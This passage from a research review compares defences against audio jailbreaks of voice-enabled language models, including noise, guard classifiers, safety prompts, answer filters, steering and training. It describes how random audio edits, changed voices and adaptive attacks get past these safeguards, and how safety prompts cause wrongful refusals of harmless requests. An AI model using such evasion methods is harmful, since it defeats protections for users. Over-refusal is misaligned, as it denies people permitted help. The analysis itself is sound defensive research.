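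| Defence | Requests that succeeded in at least one of six voices | Harmless emotional requests refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | not given | none |
| Added noise, 20 dB | 14.7% | 8.4% | 50 milliseconds |
| SmoothGuard, adapted | 9.5% | 4.0% | 420 milliseconds |

If these figures hold up, noise protects against more than fitted attacks, but Qian and Li call them pilot results. The defended rates come from separate test runs, and the table doesn't show whether the model still understood the requests, so some of the drop could be due to mishearing. Without the defense, they also found a far larger effect than Feng and colleagues did for emotional voices on the same model. If a quirk of the synthesizer caused it, the added noise may have masked that quirk, and human voices wouldn't show the same benefit.

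### Attackers can adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the optimization. When Peri and colleagues did this against one of their models, the attack's success rate rose from 2.5% to 68.2%, even with the model still adding white noise at 24 dB. The attack noise had to be much louder, about a tenth of the speech's power, which made it audible to people. The attack stopped after 100 steps, and a longer one might have done better.

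In Jin and colleagues' version of this test, on LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence except ALMGuard. The adapted attack was stronger against smoothing than with no defence, perhaps because adapting the audio to smoothing made it more robust. ALMGuard had held the unadapted attack to a 2.9% success rate, but it lowered the adapted attack's rate by only 11.9% from the original attack's 78.1%.

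Those attackers needed the model's parameters, but someone using random edits needs neither the parameters nor any knowledge of the cleaner. Every recording passes through the cleaner before it reaches the model, so any recording that succeeds already works despite the cleaning.

The main argument against relying on cleaning is that many cleaning steps, such as codec conversion and changes of tempo or pitch, are themselves edits that attackers use. Unless a cleaner turns every version of a request into exactly the same recording, each new version gives the attacker another chance. Even inaudible differences can affect the result. Hughes and colleagues found that remade files worked less often even though they sounded identical to the originals.

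Successful recordings are also sensitive to small changes in speed, so a cleaner that slightly changes the speed would stop many of them from working if the attacker had prepared them without the cleaner, but not if the attacker had found them with it in place.

Suppose cleaning the audio cuts the attacker's chance of success per try from 2% to 0.5%. With 100 independent tries, the overall chance of at least one success falls from 87% to 39%, but with 1,000 tries it is still 99%. When the chance per try is small, dividing it by four means the attacker needs about four times as many tries to have the same overall chance.

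Cleaning the audio could appear to help less across a set of requests, because some are harder than others. If success on spoken requests grows with the number of attempts at the same pace as on typed ones, cutting each request's chance of success per attempt to a quarter would lower the final Best-of-N success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59% to about 47%.

Voting over several noisy copies could do more than this. Suppose a recording gets a harmful answer 15% of the time, the average for successful Best-of-N recordings when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. If ten copies gave independent answers, the chance of a harmful majority (six or more) would be 0.14%. For a recording that works 70% of the time, it would be 85%. Voting should therefore block recordings that work only occasionally, which are most of those Best-of-N finds, but not those that work reliably. Attackers could still search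 for reliable recordings, and the provider would have to run the model ten times per request. Qian and Li's six voices are too few to test this. A better experiment would send several hundred random edits per request, with and without voting, and check that the model still understands harmless questions.

Cleaning up the audio may also not help much if the model already detects that a request is harmful but answers it anyway. *AEGIS* found that during successful jailbreaks, the model's middle layers still contained information about the risk, but this information didn't lead to a refusal later on.

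### What cleaning costs other users

In Jin and colleagues' test on clear recordings of people reading aloud, adding noise raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from about one word in 15 to one in 8. Downsampling and smoothing raised it much less. ALMGuard barely affected recognition, but it lowered the average quality of Qwen2-Audio's answers from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. Jin and colleagues call this drop negligible, though it is within a few hundredths of a point of the drop caused by added noise.

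Peri and colleagues also conclude that noise has no significant effect on helpfulness, but their appendix shows drops in all three models tested. With noise at 30 dB, their best model answered 69% of 100 harmless questions helpfully, down from 81% without noise. The other two models lost 8 and 12 points. Even at 60 dB, all three lost between 7 and 9 points, which is surprising because nobody could hear the noise at that level. Differences between runs may account for part of the loss.

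Correcting speed and pitch would make voice assistants worse at some tasks, which these tests don't measure. People rely on an assistant hearing tone when they ask it to judge how a speech sounds, help them practise pronunciation or respond to someone who is upset. Standardising pitch would also make it harder to tell a child from an adult, and a model may need to answer a child more carefully. Providers can reasonably level the volume and trim silence, since both carry little of this risk, but these corrections undo the edits that matter least.

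## What do guard models, safety prompts and extra training achieve, and what do they cost ordinary users?

Of the defences tested on altered speech, a written safety prompt works best, but it also makes models refuse many harmless requests. A guard model in front of the system inconveniences users less but stops few altered recordings. Checking the answer's text helps somewhat, with little measured effect on ordinary users. Methods that change the model itself might do better, but their published tests mostly use plain speech or noise fitted to one model.

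### One guard and one prompt on ten models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tests two defences on its ten open models. The first, VoiceShield, is a small classifier built on Whisper that screens each recording before the main model receives it. If VoiceShield labels the speech malicious, it blocks the request and the user gets a fixed refusal. The second is a safety prompt, a typed paragraph sent with the recording. It instructs the model to refuse requests for harmful guidance and to answer harmless ones normally, including fiction, history and education on sensitive topics.

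The table gives average attack success rates, with the benign refusal rate in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voice | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken text jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play rewrite | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 signal edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
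| 20 changed voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield nearly eliminated spoken text jailbreaks, which openly tell a model to ignore its rules. People rarely talk like that, so the wording is probably easy for a classifier to learn. VoiceShield barely helped when attackers placed a harmful request among harmless tasks, so it has weaknesses besides altered sound.

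Even on plain recordings, the guard wasn't very selective. The paper's timing data imply that it blocked about 40 of the 200 plain requests, of which 100 were harmful and 100 were harmless but touched on sensitive themes. Judging by the rise in benign refusal rates, around 15 of the 40 blocked requests were harmless. So the guard caught roughly a quarter of the harmful requests and wrongly blocked about one in seven of the harmless ones. The delay is negligible, at 0.14 seconds per request.

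### Why a guard can fail along with the model

An input guard receives the same altered recording as the model it protects. An attacker needs one version that gets past both:

chance per try = chance that the guard misses it × chance that the model then answers

VoiceShield seems to miss about three in four recordings of plain harmful speech. If a guard misses that share and the model answers 3% of the recordings that reach it, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has a 37% chance of at least one success, compared with 46% without the guard.

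An edit can also make the guard miss malicious speech more often. The guard was trained to detect such speech on a limited set of recordings, which may not cover the edited recording's accent, language or distortion. The model's refusal training may not cover it either, in which case both the guard and the model fail.

The results fit this explanation. VoiceShield cut the attack success rate by 38% for plain recordings, 15% for signal edits and only 4% for changed voices. The attacker's extra tries are part of the reason the guard helped less with edits and changed voices. Language may explain more of the difference than voice does, since most of the changed voices weren't speaking English. Counting how many individual recordings the guard blocked in each language would show whether that's true.

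Guards that read a transcript depend on its accuracy. Peng and colleagues considered filtering incoming requests in their benchmark but filtered only the answers, because basic speech recognition couldn't accurately transcribe some of the edited recordings.

### What a safety prompt costs

The averages for the safety prompt conceal large differences between models. These are six of the ten, without and with the prompt:

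| Model | 20 changed voices | 20 signal edits | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 55% → 1% | 62% → 1% | 6% → 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 66% → 5% | 40% → 2% | 1% → 51% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24% → 4% | 1% → 0% | 25% → 40% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 44% → 13% | 3% → 2% | 14% → 26% |
| MiDashengLM | 60% → 23% | 37% → 7% | 5% → 14% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 12% → 22% | 6% → 2% | 56% → 75% |

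With the safety prompt, Voxtral Small went from refusing one harmless request in a hundred to refusing half of them. MiDashengLM's refusals of harmless requests rose much less, but it remained easier to jailbreak. For MOSS-Audio-4B, the prompt may even have made jailbreaks with changed voices more successful, although a ten-point rise on 100 requests could be chance.

With the prompt, the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but with a much stricter threshold. Randomly refusing an extra 35% of all requests would produce the same benign refusal rate of 46%, but it would only reduce the attack success rate to about 14.5% for signal edits and 30% for changed voices. The number of plain requests that all ten models answered fell from 23 of 200 without any defence to 2 with the prompt.

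A general test can miss this drawback entirely. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *VIBE*, paired harmful spoken questions with harmless ones in nearly the same words, such as how to obtain an official bank statement. They gave Qwen2-Audio two safety prompts, AdaShield and FigStep, borrowed from image models.

| Prompt | Harmful questions refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Refusals on a general audio test |
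|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.8% |
| FigStep | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.6% |

A developer who ran only the general test, AIR-Bench, would conclude that both prompts were nearly free. Lin and colleagues combine the first two columns into a balanced rate:

balanced refusal rate = ½ × ( harmful refused + harmless answered )

Neither prompt improved this figure, which was 70.2% without a prompt, 69.8% with AdaShield and 63.2% with FigStep. The formula gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and harmful answers. For requests about weapons, a developer might reasonably accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer, but that is hard to justify for questions about bank statements.

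### A safety instruction in the recording

Cheng and colleagues tried putting the safety instruction in the audio. A synthetic voice tells the model that it "should refuse to generate illegal, harmful or unethical content", and the request follows after a second of silence. They added this clip, unedited, to the start of both plain and edited recordings.

The instruction lowered the attack success rate in every model tested, but the paper calls the remaining rates "concerningly high". It didn't test harmless requests. Unlike the prompt in the ten-model comparison, the instruction doesn't tell the model to answer harmless requests normally, so wrongful refusals could well be common.

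Another drawback of a spoken safety instruction is that it arrives in the same recording as the request, so a model may take both as coming from the user. The attacker's request also comes after the instruction. A typed system prompt arrives separately, so a speaker can't alter it. The spoken version seems useful mainly for a model that accepts no typed instructions.

### Checking the answer's text

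A classifier that checks the model's answer doesn't need to understand the recording, because it reads the same kind of text whether the request was fast, echoing or whispered. Peng and colleagues tested two such classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure content filter, alongside three safety prompts. The table shows averages across their twelve models, again with the paper's mislabelled attack rates corrected. The last column is accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice science questions.

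| Defence | 18 single edits | Best-of-N, 600 tries | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 37.8% | 72.9% | 40.2% |
| Azure filter on answers | 42.0% | 81.8% | 40.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 40.8% | 82.5% | 38.1% |
| FigStep prompt | 30.4% | 80.2% | 38.0% |
| AdaShield prompt | 30.2% | 60.2% | 34.0% |

Answer checks hardly affected the quiz results, but a filter is unlikely to block the answer to a school science question. A fair test of how the checks affect ordinary users would use harmless questions on sensitive subjects, as Lin and colleagues did for prompts.

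AdaShield was the strongest defence against edited speech, but it lowered accuracy, mainly in weaker models. DiVA's accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 9.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.3 points from 87.0%. The wording may have contributed to these losses, because the team adapted the prompts by replacing words such as "image" with "audio". The FigStep prompt, for example, tells the model to check for "text in the audio". A prompt written for speech might lower accuracy less.

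Llama Guard must have missed a larger share of harmful answers to edited requests than to plain ones. On plain recordings, it cut the attack success rate from 21.5% to 0.4%, missing only about 2% of the successful answers. If it missed answers to edited requests equally rarely and independently, at least one harmful answer would get through for no more than about 30% of the requests that had succeeded without the filter, even if all 18 versions of each request drew one. That would leave an attack success rate of about 16%, but the measured rate was 37.8%. Perhaps the answers to edited requests were vaguer, or the judge and the filter disagreed about them more often. Editing the audio can therefore still affect a filter that checks answers, by changing the answer.

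The choice of judge also matters here. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and Llama Guard 3 as the filter. If a study used Llama Guard 3 for both, the measured attack success rate would be zero however much harm the filter missed, because the judge would miss the same harm.

In a live conversation, the model may start speaking before it has finished generating its answer. A provider then has to either delay the speech or cut it off after the user has heard part of the answer, as OpenAI's GPT-Live system can do.

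### Patching and steering the model's internal states

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, proposed repairing the signals inside the model. They fitted noise to 246 harmful questions in three voices, which made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79.5% of them. Then they measured how strongly each artificial neuron responded to the noise:

sensitivity = average over the recording of | activation with noise − activation without noise |

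Activation patching replaces the values of the most sensitive neurons with their values from a clean recording. Patching 20% of the neurons in the language model blocked 99% of the attacks. The model's answers on AIR-Bench scored an average of 6.83 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.77 without the defence.

Those two results come from different versions of the defence. The safety test took its clean values from the original recording, before anyone added noise. A real provider wouldn't have that recording, so the quality test used the output of noise-removal software instead. The software alone blocked 99.2% of attacks, so the full system may still work well, but the experiment didn't measure the full system's safety. The defence also triples the computation.

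Djanibekov and colleagues didn't test the method on changes of speed, pitch or accent, and it isn't well suited to those changes. A sped-up recording has fewer positions than the original, so their activations don't line up. Noise removal doesn't remove an accent, so the "clean" values reflect it too.

The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model but optimized the noise without the defence in place, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence. The paper argues that a defence that stops this attacker needs no testing against weaker ones. But random edits work differently from optimized noise, so the defence may not stop weaker attackers who use them.

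The quality tests used general audio questions and included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding a constant to 0.1% of the speech encoder's neurons appeared to block every attack, but the quality tests showed that it raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 85.9%. The model had mostly stopped understanding speech, and the safety metric counted its broken answers as safe.

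Steering instead pushes every internal state in a fixed direction while the model writes its answer:

new state = old state + α × v

For text models, v is often a refusal direction like the one Roh and colleagues calculated, and α sets the strength. When Lin and colleagues calculated v from spoken requests, steering raised the attack success rate on both Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. In their t-SNE plots, typed harmful and harmless requests overlap in early layers and separate later, but spoken ones are separate from the start, which may leave no useful path from one group to the other. This explanation is less well established than the rise in attack success because it relies on those plots.

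SARSteer takes v from written refusals instead. It finds the main directions in which harmless requests vary and removes the part of v that lies along them, so that steering disturbs harmless requests less. Lin and colleagues report that the model refuses more harmful speech and still answers harmless requests. Their test design includes harmless look-alikes, which is an advantage over SPIRIT. Their stated goals cover plain harmful speech, harmless speech and general ability, but not edited recordings or an attacker who adapts to the steering.

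### Training the model to refuse better

The method from Yang and colleagues, described earlier, trains a model to separate harmful and harmless questions in its internal states. It raised wrongful refusals by only 0.88 percentage points on average across three Qwen models, which was 5.79 points better than the best ordinary fine-tuning method they tried.

Even with ordinary fine-tuning, training on closely matched pairs of harmless and harmful questions cut wrongful refusals by an average of 6.19 points with similar safety. In one pair, the harmless question asks how to teach a dog to befriend cats, and the harmful one differs by a single word. The pairs presumably help because a model can't tell the two questions apart by detecting alarming topics. Training took about 35 minutes on two GPUs, and a penalty on large parameter changes helped preserve the model's other abilities.

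Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to fix models that answer plain harmful questions. They leave open whether the trained models can resist edits to the audio signal, or someone who searches for weaknesses after the training.

Adversarial training is meant for attackers who search. At each step, software looks for the small noise δ that most weakens the refusal, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it refuses anyway:

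choose θ to minimize the largest value of loss( refusal | x + δ ), with every |δ(t)| ≤ ε

Alexos and colleagues (Interspeech 2025) applied this to a speech model, using synthetic harmful recordings. The survey in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that this made the model safer than standard alignment did, but it gives no figures for that result, for simple edits or for harmless requests. Training on faint noise may not protect against simple edits, because an edit such as raising a voice by four semitones changes most values in the waveform by far more than the small ε in the formula.

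The obvious remedy is to train on refusals in many voices, speeds and rooms, but there seems to be no published test of whether this works. The harmless requests in the training data would need the same audio edits as the harmful ones. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse any request with an echo, including harmless ones from people in tiled kitchens. A convincing test would apply edits left out of training to both harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, and would give an attacker several hundred tries against the finished model.

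### Limiting repeated attempts

Even a weak defence is useful if the attacker has few tries. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, Best-of-N needed an average of 58 tries on the requests it broke. The Azure filter raised this to 118 and AdaShield to 106. These averages leave out requests that Best-of-N failed to break in 600 tries, so they understate the extra effort the defences require.

If a filter cuts an attack's chance of success from 2% to 1% per try, an attacker with 600 independent tries still succeeds over 99% of the time. If the attacker is limited to 20 tries, the filter lowers the overall chance of success from 33% to 18%.

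Counting refusals per account works badly alongside a defence that refuses too much. Suppose a provider suspends any account with five refusals in ten requests, and someone asks ten harmless questions on sensitive subjects. At the undefended benign refusal rate of 17.1%, the provider would suspend about 2% of such users. At the 46.1% rate with the safety prompt, it would suspend 52%. (This assumes that refusals are independent and equally likely for each question.)

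Counting near-identical requests would be fairer, but people repeat themselves when a voice assistant mishears them, and speakers with unfamiliar accents may have to do so more often. A limit of three or four repeats would mostly catch frustrated users. A limit of 20 or 30 would affect few of them and still stop an average Best-of-N attack well before its 58th try, unless the attacker spread the attempts over several accounts.
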